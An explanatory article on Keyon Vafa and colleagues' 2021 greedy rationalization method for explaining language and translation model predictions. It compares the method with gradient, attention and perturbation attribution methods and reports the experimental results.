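# Keyon Vafa's work on rationales for sequence models

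## How predictions were explained by input words before 2021

Keyon Vafa is a computer scientist who completed a doctorate at Columbia University in 2023 under David Blei and then became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) asked which earlier words in a text a language model needs to make its prediction of the next word. In their opening example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicts "constitutionality" after "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the". It makes the same prediction from just four of those words: "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". The final "the" is kept because GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most language models, and a transformer computes each prediction from its internal representation of the token just before it.

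A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. GPT-2 is a sequence model, meaning that it predicts each token from the tokens before it, which form the context. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃, …) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

A text of 500 tokens involves 500 predictions, and a user may want an explanation of any of them. A rationale is a subset of the context offered as an explanation of one prediction. It is sufficient if the model still ranks the same next token first when given only those tokens. The full context is always sufficient but explains very little, so a useful rationale also has to be short.

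Researchers judge such explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, which researchers usually measure by comparing it with words that human annotators have marked. An explanation can meet one standard but not the other. For example, if a classifier labels a film review as negative and a tool highlights the word "terrible", most readers will accept the explanation, even if the classifier relied on the reviewer's name.

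### Deleting a word, and the gradient as a shortcut

The most direct test of whether a word matters is to delete it and run the model again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the resulting score as

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the original prediction y given the full input x, and x₋ᵢ is the input without word i. This leave-one-out score is a simple case of feature attribution, the general name for methods that score each input token by its importance to a prediction. Occlusion works the same way but puts a blank, such as a vector of zeros, in the word's place. Either method takes n extra runs of the model for an input of n words. Both also underrate words that back each other up, since deleting one of two synonyms changes little while the other remains.

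Gradients estimate all n scores with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A network represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. Some researchers used the length of the gradient (its norm) as the score, which captures how sensitive the prediction is to a token but not whether the token makes the prediction more or less likely. Others multiplied the gradient by the embedding, which estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

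This estimate can be badly wrong outside the immediate neighborhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method assigns x no importance, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire rise in the output. Networks that fit their data well often operate in such flat regions, where their gradients are saturated, meaning close to zero even for the words that determined the prediction.

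Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The method starts from a neutral baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral. The baseline is the method's weak point for language. A black picture is a reasonable way to represent the absence of input to an image classifier, but the zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text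 is not a word, and neither are the points on the path to it.

They also acknowledged that they knew of no experiment that could show an attribution to be right. If the output drops after someone removes the top-ranked features, the ranking may be good, or the network may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. They argued from axioms instead. Later work found that an adversary can distort the scores without changing the model's prediction, a problem that Vafa and colleagues cite against gradients.

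### Attention weights

In each layer, a transformer updates the vector at one position with a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. These attention weights are positive and sum to one. They can seem to explain the model's predictions, with larger weights marking more important words.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading in two ways. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, older recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, and trained them for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. First, they compared attention weights with gradient scores. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a much simpler network that treats words independently, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Second, they looked for different attention weights that would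 leave the output unchanged. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" instead, and the network's output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Read as explanations, the two sets of weights conflict, because they attribute the same output to different words.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied within months, accepting the correlation result but rejecting the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and adjusted them separately for every text, which leaves so much freedom that alternative weights are almost certain to exist. Finding them shows only that attention is *an* explanation, not the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to produce deviant attention weights, then used each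 network's weights to guide a simple model that looks at every word in isolation. On film reviews, that model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the deviant weights. The ordinary weights evidently carried information about which words matter. On a set of medical records about anemia, however, the deviant weights did just as well as the ordinary ones.

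Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took an intermediate position. They altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recommended gradients and other input saliency methods instead, because these are meant to measure the relevance of inputs. They also pointed out that the debate had mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Both sides' results are therefore limited evidence about GPT-2, which has many stacked layers of attention.

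After the first layer, the vector at the position of "challenge" already contains information from "Supreme" and "Court", so a higher layer's weight on that vector is no longer a weight on the word "challenge". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input with attention rollout. A transformer layer adds its attention output to its input vector, so they first average each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, giving A = 0.5W + 0.5I. They then multiply these matrices from the top layer down to the first. Each entry of the product sums over all the paths information could have taken from one input token to one final position.

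Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that had to decide whether the verb after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with the scores from blanking out words one at a time, and rollout had 0.71. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They also warned against applying rollout to models that predict the next token, which include GPT-2, without first correcting for position. Later positions in these models can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so early tokens accumulate weight merely because they come early.

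In March 2021, the survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* described the use of attention for interpretation as "still an open discussion". In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) were still arguing that the formal case against attention was mistaken. Vafa and colleagues applied the two standards to the evidence up to 2021 and concluded that explanations from attention may well be plausible but are generally not faithful.

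### Removing many words at once

Leave-one-out changes only one word of the text. Input reduction, a procedure from Feng and colleagues, repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the scores for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter to the prediction.

The words left after input reduction mostly made no sense. One system was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the system still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On questions of this kind, reduction lowered people's F1 score from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100. Asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words deleted at random, people picked the reduced one only 54% of the time.

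By the definition above, "did" is a sufficient rationale for the system's answer, so a sufficient rationale may not be recognizable as an explanation. Feng and colleagues attributed this more to the model than to the method, because neural networks are overconfident on inputs very unlike their training data, such as one-word questions. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The words that such a procedure finds therefore depend heavily on how the model has learned to handle incomplete text.

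*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that also removes many words at once, but at random. LIME generates thousands of partial copies of a text and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and giving weight to only a handful of words. These word weights are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, and it can expose faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers.

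Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model is a poor summary where the network's behavior depends on combinations of words. The explanation is also uncertain because the copies are random, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined in detail. For sequence models, the biggest problem is the amount of computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one of their timing tests. With that many samples per prediction, explaining every prediction in a 1,000-token text would take five million runs of the language model.

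### Classifiers that select their own evidence

All these methods explain a model that has already been trained, and most of them rank the input words without giving a cutoff. A separate line of research built the selection of words into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector picks words from the input, and a predictor makes its prediction from those words alone. The training data contain no marked rationales, so the selector learns from the predictor's errors and from two penalties, one on the number of words and one on breaks between them. The penalties favor short, connected phrases. From a beer review with five stars for appearance, a good selector would pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

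Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million beer reviews. They checked whether the selected words fell within the sentences that annotators had assigned to the relevant aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% did, compared with 81% for a model that chose words by attention and 38% for a linear classifier. These percentages measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is that the predictor receives only the selected words, so it cannot have used any others. But the method explains only a model built to produce rationales, not an existing model.

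Later versions mostly trained both networks to maximize one quantity, averaged over the data and over the selector's choices:

log p(y | x_S) − λ|S|

Here S is the set of selected words, p(y | x_S) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y from those words alone, and λ sets the penalty for each additional word. The selector usually samples a subset of words from a probability distribution. Vafa and colleagues proved that the best selector does not need this randomness. Because an average can never exceed its largest term, the selector does best by always picking the single best subset. They also noted that the objective trades length against probability but does not require the selected words to be sufficient. In practice, some of these selectors returned no words at all.

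A sequence model needs a separate rationale for the prediction at each position, whereas a review with one label needs only one. With separate rationales, the predictor is no longer guaranteed to work only from the selected words, because a transformer training on a text of T tokens computes one vector per position and uses these vectors for all T predictions. Suppose the rationale for "constitutionality" includes "challenge" but leaves out "Supreme". The vector at "challenge" is also used to predict the next word, "to". If the rationale for "to" includes "Supreme", that vector already contains information about "Supreme", so the model can use the excluded word to predict "constitutionality".

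The leak would stop if the model computed a fresh set of vectors for every prediction. But a transformer compares each token with every other, so one pass over a text of T tokens takes on the order of T² operations, and T separate passes take on the order of T³. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at a time, so training it this way would take up to a thousand times as much computation. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave up the trained selector and searched for each prediction's rationale afterwards, adding one token at a time.

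## The 2021 method: the smallest set of words that gives the same prediction

Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale for a token yₜ as the smallest part of the context from which the model still predicts yₜ. Write S for a set of positions in the text and y_S for the tokens at those positions. The task is then to

minimize |S| over all S ⊆ {1, …, t − 1}, subject to argmax_y′ p(y′ | y_S) = yₜ

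Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, y′ stands for any token in the vocabulary, and the condition after "subject to" is sufficiency. Several subsets may tie for the smallest, and any of them can serve as the rationale. The tokens keep their original positions, so "Court" still counts as the third word of its sentence when the first two are missing.

This is close to the objective for classifiers that select their own evidence. For a text x with label y, the best selector picks the S that minimizes

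λ|S| − log p(y | x_S)

This formula, however, lets brevity make up for a wrong prediction. Suppose a classifier with several labels gives the right one a probability of 0.2 with no words and 0.5 with one particular word. With λ = 1, the empty rationale has a loss of 1.61 and the one-word rationale has a loss of 1.69, so the empty one is chosen. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that two systems of this type tended to select either the whole text or none of it. The penalty may not be the only cause, since they also found that one of the two was very sensitive to its training settings and random seed. Vafa and colleagues made sufficiency a hard constraint, so a rationale can be empty only if the model would predict the word with no context.

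### Adding one word at a time

A context of t − 1 tokens has 2^(t−1) subsets, a number with 301 digits when t = 1,000. Exhaustive search tries the shortest subsets first and stops when it finds a sufficient one, but if that subset has ten tokens, the search must first rule out about 2.7 × 10²¹ smaller ones. Vafa and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

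Their alternative, greedy rationalization, builds up one rationale and never goes back on a choice. At each step it tries every token not yet in S and adds the position k that gives the predicted token the highest probability:

k = argmax_j p(yₜ | y_(S ∪ {j})), then S ← S ∪ {k}

The search stops as soon as yₜ ranks first. If the model ranks yₜ first given the full context, the search is certain to end, because at worst it adds every token.

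Vafa and colleagues illustrate one step of the algorithm with the text "The loud and hungry dogs", which the model continues with "bark". The rationale already contains "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "loud" gives 0.41, "and" gives 0.03 and "hungry" gives 0.13. The algorithm adds "loud" because it gives the highest probability, and continues only if another word still ranks above "bark".

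The search starts from "dogs" because every rationale for a transformer includes the last token. The model runs separately on each candidate subset, without the other words, which prevents the leak that made trained selectors impractical for sequence models.

The same procedure works for translation, where the model predicts each word from the source sentence and the translation so far. A rationale can contain words from both, and each step adds whichever source or target word helps most.

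Suppose again that t = 1,000 and that the final rationale has m = 10 tokens. The search takes ten steps and tries just under 1,000 candidates at each, so it runs the model about 10,000 times, but never on more than ten tokens. Attention takes at most on the order of m² operations per run, so the whole search takes on the order of

m steps × t candidates × m² = m³t

For a 10-token rationale and a 1,000-token context, the search takes m³t operations, or one million, the same as the t² operations for a single run on the full context. With the same context, the search takes eight times as many operations as the single run for a 20-token rationale, and a thousand times as many for a 100-token rationale.

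This comparison understates how much computation the method needs, because it leaves out the layers that process each token separately, which account for most of GPT-2's computation at this length. The ten-token search sends about 55,000 tokens through those layers, compared with about 1,000 for the single run. Explaining every prediction in a 1,000-token text with ten-token rationales would take about five million runs. This matches the earlier figure for LIME, though LIME's runs would be on much longer inputs.

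When Vafa and colleagues timed the search, it took 0.30 seconds with the shortened inputs and 1.22 seconds with full-length inputs. Exhaustive search took more than 60 seconds.

### When two words matter only together

A greedy search can miss the shortest rationale if two words are informative together but not separately. For example, suppose a model predicts "computer" after "The office replaced the hard drive in his". The search starts with the last word, "his", already in the rationale.

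| Words given to the model | Probability of "computer" | Ranked first? |
|---|---|---|
| his | 0.01 | no |
| his, hard | 0.03 | no |
| his, drive | 0.04 | no |
| his, office | 0.10 | no |
| his, office, hard | 0.12 | no |
| his, office, drive | 0.15 | no |
| his, hard, drive | 0.60 | yes |
| his, office, hard, drive | 0.65 | yes |

If the remaining words help less at every step, the algorithm first adds "office", then "drive", then "hard", and returns four words. Three would have been enough, because "office" is unnecessary once "hard" and "drive" are both present, but the algorithm never checks whether earlier words are still necessary. In a longer text with many words like "office", it could add several of them before it had both "hard" and "drive".

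Vafa and colleagues based their greedy search on an analogy with the set cover problem, where the task is to cover n items with as few of the available sets as possible. A greedy search always takes the set that covers the most uncovered items, and its solution is at most about ln n times as large as the best one. That guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a set never covers more new items later than it would have earlier. But in the table, "hard" adds 0.02 to the probability when the model has only "his", and 0.56 when it also has "drive". The guarantee therefore does not carry over to language models, and Vafa and colleagues prove no bound of their own.

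Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, had already rejected diminishing returns as an assumption about learned models, and they searched in the opposite direction. Their algorithm starts with the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose removal lowers the output least. When everything is masked, it restores features in reverse order until the original decision returns. In the example, it would discard "office" early, because masking it lowers the output by 0.05, and keep "hard" and "drive". They also prove that no single feature of the resulting subset can be masked without losing the decision, which greedy rationalization cannot guarantee. However, backward selection takes about 500,000 runs for 1,000 tokens, many on hundreds of tokens, so it loses the short inputs that make the greedy search practical.

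No fast algorithm is likely to guarantee a subset close to the smallest possible size. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, studied ReLU networks and replaced the features outside the subset with fixed baseline values. They proved that, for an input with n features, even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient subset to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Returning the entire input is already within a factor of n of the best nonempty answer, so the theorem leaves fast algorithms almost no room for improvement in the worst case. However, Bassan and colleagues point out that this worst-case result does not determine how heuristics perform in practice.

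### Predictions from incomplete text

The search also assumes that the model's probabilities are meaningful when most of the text is missing. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) give an example in *sequential rationales*, the code released with the method. An ordinary language model can sensibly continue "I ate some ice cream because I was", but not if "ate", "ice" and the second "I" are removed. A user can still run the model on the remaining words, but its training included no such inputs.

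There is a correct answer to what a model should predict from part of a context, and the model's own predictions from whole contexts determine it. Let f be the model's direct output. For a text of three tokens with the second one missing, the rules of probability give

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σₖ f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) × f(y₂ = k | y₁)

The sum covers every token k that could fill the gap, weighting the model's prediction for the third token given the first token and k by the probability of k after the first token. A model is compatible if f(y₃ | y₁) equals this sum. The p in the definition of a rationale is strictly this sum, but computing it is impractical for longer gaps. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so two missing tokens already allow about 2.5 billion combinations. Greedy rationalization therefore uses f in place of p, which is safe only if the model is compatible.

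GPT-2, as OpenAI released it, does not predict reliably when earlier words are missing from its input. Vafa and colleagues gave it a single token, "the", at different positions. In first position, GPT-2 made reasonable predictions for the next word. At later positions, with nothing before it, the top prediction after "the" was another "the". This is a serious problem for the search because its first steps use only one or two tokens from somewhere in the middle of a text. An error at this stage can add the wrong word to the rationale, and the algorithm cannot remove it later.

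### Training with words missing

The remedy is to train the model on incomplete contexts. Ordinary training maximizes the log probability of each token given everything before it. With word dropout, the model instead maximizes

E_y E_S [ Σₜ log f(yₜ | y_(S<t)) ]

where y is a text from the training data, S is a random subset of its positions, and S<t is the part of S that comes before position t.

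The theory comes from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which proves that the best possible model under such an objective predicts correctly from every subset. Because the subsets are random, the objective is a sum with a separate term for each subset, and each term is largest when the model's prediction from that subset equals the true probability in the data. If the predictions from partial and whole contexts all match the probabilities in the same data, they are also consistent with one another.

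Real training only approaches this optimum. Jethani and colleagues tested how close it gets, using synthetic data with 11 features, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They used both the single model and the separate models to score the features that four explanation methods had selected. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the single model's scores were at most 0.027 lower than the separate models' scores. That is encouraging, but a context of 1,024 tokens has 2^1024 subsets, and a language model's training will cover almost none of them.

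Vafa and colleagues checked the effect on an artificial language in which the right answers are known. Each text begins with 17 random binary digits, then an equals sign, then whichever digit occurred more often. They trained one model in the ordinary way and one with word dropout. Given full contexts, both reached a perplexity of 1.80. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. A value of 1.80 is about the lowest possible here because most of the tokens are random digits.

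The two models differed on incomplete texts. If only one of the 17 digits is visible and it is a 1, the probability of a majority of 1s is about 0.60. The ordinary model did not account for the missing digits and was often far too confident. Its perfect score on complete texts did not reveal this problem. The model trained with word dropout predicted probabilities that closely matched the true ones.

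For real text, Vafa and colleagues chose each random subset by first drawing the number of tokens, with every number equally likely, and then drawing a random subset of that size. Keeping or dropping each token on a coin flip would have made every subset equally likely, but 99% of the subsets of a 1,024-token text would then have had between 464 and 560 tokens. The search needs subsets of about ten tokens, which would almost never have come up. The researchers also mixed word dropout with ordinary training on complete contexts so that the model would not lose its original ability. The released code uses the two in equal shares.

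Bassan and colleagues object that random masking does not settle which features to mask or how many, and that it may remove critical features and harm the model's performance. The two-part sampling is indeed a practical choice about how many tokens to mask. But there is a good reason to choose the tokens at random, which is that a random selection cannot reveal the answer. Jethani and colleagues showed that a learned selection can, when the selector and the predictor train together. One such system recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the position of the chosen pixel encoded the digit.

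The training can start from an existing model. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) in 15 hours on one graphics processor, and afterwards the model no longer repeated "the". This checks only one simple input, though, and for longer pieces of real text nobody can compute the exact probabilities for comparison. One attraction of the method is that the search uses only the model's output probabilities, without gradients or attention weights. But the method also needs fine-tuning, and someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually cannot retrain it with word dropout.

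GPT-2 Large's performance on complete texts improved, with perplexity on held-out text falling from 18.3 to 17.1. This was probably due to the training text rather than word dropout. OpenAI never released the web pages it used to train GPT-2, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a public replica of that collection, and the test text came from the same source. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity also fell, from 19.97 to 17.61, in the version of the experiment they published for people with a single 12-gigabyte graphics processor.

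The German-to-English translation model is a cleaner test because its ordinary training and its fine-tuning used the same data. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed at 34.8 after fine-tuning. The rationales explain the fine-tuned model's predictions, which could still differ individually from the original model's even though the average score didn't change.

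## The 2021 experiments and their results

Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationalization with six feature attribution methods. Three used gradients: gradient norms, gradients multiplied by embeddings, and integrated gradients. The other three used attention: attention rollout, the last layer's attention weights, and the attention weights averaged over all layers.

These methods give each token a fixed rank but no cutoff, so Vafa and colleagues added tokens in ranked order until the rationale was sufficient. Greedy rationalization stops by the same rule, but it reruns the model after each addition to choose the next token, so it can skip tokens that repeat information already in the rationale.

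Sufficiency is a common test of faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, define it as a difference between two probabilities:

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale alone and y is the model's original prediction. A small difference means the rationale supports the prediction almost as well as the full text. DeYoung and colleagues compare rankings at a fixed length, the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. In the 2021 experiments the length varied, and every rationale was sufficient by construction. A graded score could still have differed between methods, but mostly because of how far the last token added to the rationale raised the probability past the stopping point.

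High sufficiency scores can also be misleading. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a text classifier a detector that distinguished complete texts from fragments. The classifier treated complete texts as before, but gave fragments whatever confidence would improve the scores. On film reviews, randomly highlighted words then scored 0.77 out of 1 on sufficiency and a companion measure combined, while LIME's highlights scored 0.37 without the detector. A sufficiency score therefore depends partly on how a model handles fragments. Word dropout also changes how a model handles them, but it aims for correct probabilities rather than high ones.

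Vafa and colleagues needed another test of faithfulness, so they constructed texts in which they knew that some of the words were irrelevant.

### A prompt with an irrelevant sentence

Vafa and colleagues started with a published list of analogies, which pairs words such as countries and their capitals, and wrote a template for each type of pair. In the template for capitals, the narrator's flight lands in Japan. The next sentence, in parentheses, is about a nightmare involving the narrator's grandmother. The text ends with "I was staying in the capital," and GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo". A faithful rationale should include "Japan" and leave out the nightmare. The researchers kept only the prompts for which GPT-2 made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence.

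They also ran an exhaustive search on 40 examples to find the smallest sufficient rationale for each. The third column below gives the average ratio of each method's rationale length to that minimum.

| Method | Average tokens | Ratio to the minimum | Rationales with nothing from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Gradients × embeddings | 38.0 | 7.4 | 1% |
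| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 12% |
| Last-layer attention | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Averaged attention | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |

Greedy rationales were about half as long as those of the best rival method, and on average only 20% longer than the minimum. But the 40 examples are probably easier than most, because their smallest rationales had six tokens or fewer. A greedy search has more chances to go wrong when rationales are longer, so the 20% figure is good evidence only for short ones.

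Every method included the key word, such as "Japan", at least 99% of the time. The methods differed in how often they included tokens from the irrelevant sentence, but 57% of the greedy rationales still contained at least one. This isn't necessarily a failure of the search, because even the smallest sufficient rationale might include such a token. GPT-2 can predict "Tokyo" without the irrelevant sentence, but a comma or a pronoun from it may still raise the word's probability.

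Length also accounts for much of the difference in the last column, since a longer rationale has more chances to include an irrelevant token. Suppose that every token after the first has the same independent chance of coming from the irrelevant sentence. That chance must be about one in eight for 43% of greedy rationalization's 7.1-token rationales to avoid the sentence, and about the same for 13% of last-layer attention's 16.7-token rationales to avoid it. By this rough calculation, greedy rationalization avoided the sentence more often because it needed fewer tokens, not because each token was less likely to be irrelevant. Averaged attention did much worse than its length would predict, so length does not fully explain the gap for every method.

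Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 without the fine-tuning, partly to check that word dropout had not disadvantaged the competing methods. The average greedy rationale grew from 7.1 to 13.1 tokens, only slightly shorter than averaged attention's rationales on the fine-tuned model. The share that avoided the irrelevant sentence fell from 43% to 30%. The short rationales therefore depend on the fine-tuning as well as the search.

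The size of the advantage also depends on the model. When Vafa and colleagues ran the test on the smaller GPT-2 Medium, again with fine-tuning, 63% of greedy rationales contained no tokens from the irrelevant sentence, compared with 32% for the best competing method. Greedy rationales averaged 7.8 tokens, close to the figure for the larger model.

### Passages with human rationales

No dataset of human rationales for language modeling existed, so Vafa and colleagues made one from passages in Lambada, a word-prediction test that Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The LAMBADA dataset*. People can guess the last word of a Lambada passage, but only from the broader context. The dataset's creators kept passages on which simple language models failed. In one passage, a menacing man offers the narrator a proposition that the narrator won't be able to "refuse".

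To annotate a passage, one person, the selector, read all of it and ranked its words by how much they would help someone guess the last one. A second person, the predictor, then saw the words one at a time, in that order, and tried to guess the last word. The words shown when the predictor guessed correctly became the human rationale. Vafa and colleagues left out passages in which the last word also appeared earlier, since the guess could then be trivial. They collected rationales for 107 passages, and agreement between annotators was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect.

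Like the experiments' treatment of the rival methods, this procedure uses one fixed ranking and stops at the first correct prediction. The result also depends on the predictor, because someone who guesses well needs fewer words.

Vafa and colleagues scored only the passages whose last word GPT-2 predicted correctly, about 60 of the 107. Greedy rationales had an F1 score of 0.35 against the human rationales, and the next-best method scored 0.28. On GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 0.34 and 0.26. With so few passages, the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but greedy rationalization scored highest on both models.

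All these scores are low, partly because the models needed many more words than people did. The average greedy rationale had 17.9 tokens, and the average human rationale had 6.0 words. Even if an 18-token rationale contained all six words of a human one, with each word a single token, its F1 score would be only 0.50. The other methods produced even longer rationales. On GPT-2 Medium, the method with the shortest of these averaged 51.3 tokens, compared with 18.9 for the greedy search.

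Vafa and colleagues also compared the methods after a fixed number of tokens. After five, averaged attention agreed better with people than greedy rationalization did, both on F1 and on overlap, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set. But the attention ranking needed many more tokens to reach a sufficient set, and these lowered its final score. On this dataset, greedy rationalization's advantage was that it reached sufficiency with few words, which is what the algorithm optimizes, rather than that it was better at finding the words people consider most important.

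### Two translations joined together

For the translation experiment, Vafa and colleagues had their fine-tuned German-to-English model translate 1,000 sentences, then joined each sentence and its translation to another randomly chosen pair. The model had produced each translation from its own source sentence alone, so the rationale for a word in that translation should not include anything from the other pair. A token in the rationale that comes from the other pair is called a crossover.

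| Method | Crossovers per rationale, German side | Crossovers per rationale, English side | Rationales with any, German side | Rationales with any, English side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Gradients × embeddings | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
| Last-layer attention | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Averaged attention | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
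| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |

Greedy rationales had the fewest crossovers on average on both sides, but 9% of them had at least one on the German side, compared with 6% for gradient norms and 8% for averaged attention. The gradient-norm rationales with German crossovers averaged nearly seven tokens from the wrong sentence, while the greedy ones averaged between one and two. These averages are the mean number of crossovers divided by the share of rationales affected.

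This test checks faithfulness better than agreement with annotators does, because the source of each translation is a fact about what the model did. It is still imperfect, because the model translated the sentences separately but the explanation methods worked on the joined text, where the model could make some use of the neighboring sentence. A crossover might accurately reflect that use.

### Comparison with human word alignments

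The last experiment used 500 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The pairs came from RWTH Aachen's *Gold Alignment for the Europarl German-English Corpus*, which is based on the proceedings of the European Parliament. The translation model was trained on a different collection, IWSLT14, so the test sentences also differed from its training data in subject and style.

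Vafa and colleagues found a rationale for each word of the reference translation and compared it with the human alignment. Their main measure was the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links that a method proposes, S is the set that annotators marked as sure, and P is the set they marked as at least possible, so P includes S. The error rate, where zero is perfect, was 0.78 for greedy rationalization and 0.82 for the two best other methods, gradient norms and averaged attention.

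The formula penalizes extra words heavily. If a word has one sure link, a method that finds the right word and four others has an error rate of 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. With nine others, the rate is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. Greedy rationales averaged 4.9 tokens and the other methods' averaged at least 10.2, so the greedy search would probably have had a lower error rate even if it was no better at finding the aligned word.

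Averaged attention ranked a correctly aligned word first 66% of the time, slightly more often than greedy rationalization (64%) or gradient norms (63%). As on Lambada, the attention ranking started at least as well as greedy rationalization, but greedy rationalization did better once the rationale had to be sufficient.

Error rates near 0.8 are also high by the standards of word alignment. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested on the same human alignments but took only the highest-scoring German word for each English word. Their transformer's attention weights had an error rate of 53.4%, a simple gradient method 51.1%, and GIZA++, a program made for word alignment, 21.0%. Ding and colleagues trained their models on Europarl, so their figures are not directly comparable with Vafa and colleagues'. Still, a sufficient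 rationale is clearly a poor tool for aligning words, because it has to contain whatever the model needs to choose the next English word, and that can include grammar and earlier words as well as the German equivalent.

Ding and colleagues also warn about using reference translations. A model may give the next reference word a low probability, and an explanation of a word the model would not have chosen is likely to be noisy.

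### How much the tests show about faithfulness

The Lambada and alignment experiments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The two standards can diverge widely in translation models. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), which used the same gold alignments, concluded that attention weights largely explain a model's predictions even though they align words badly.

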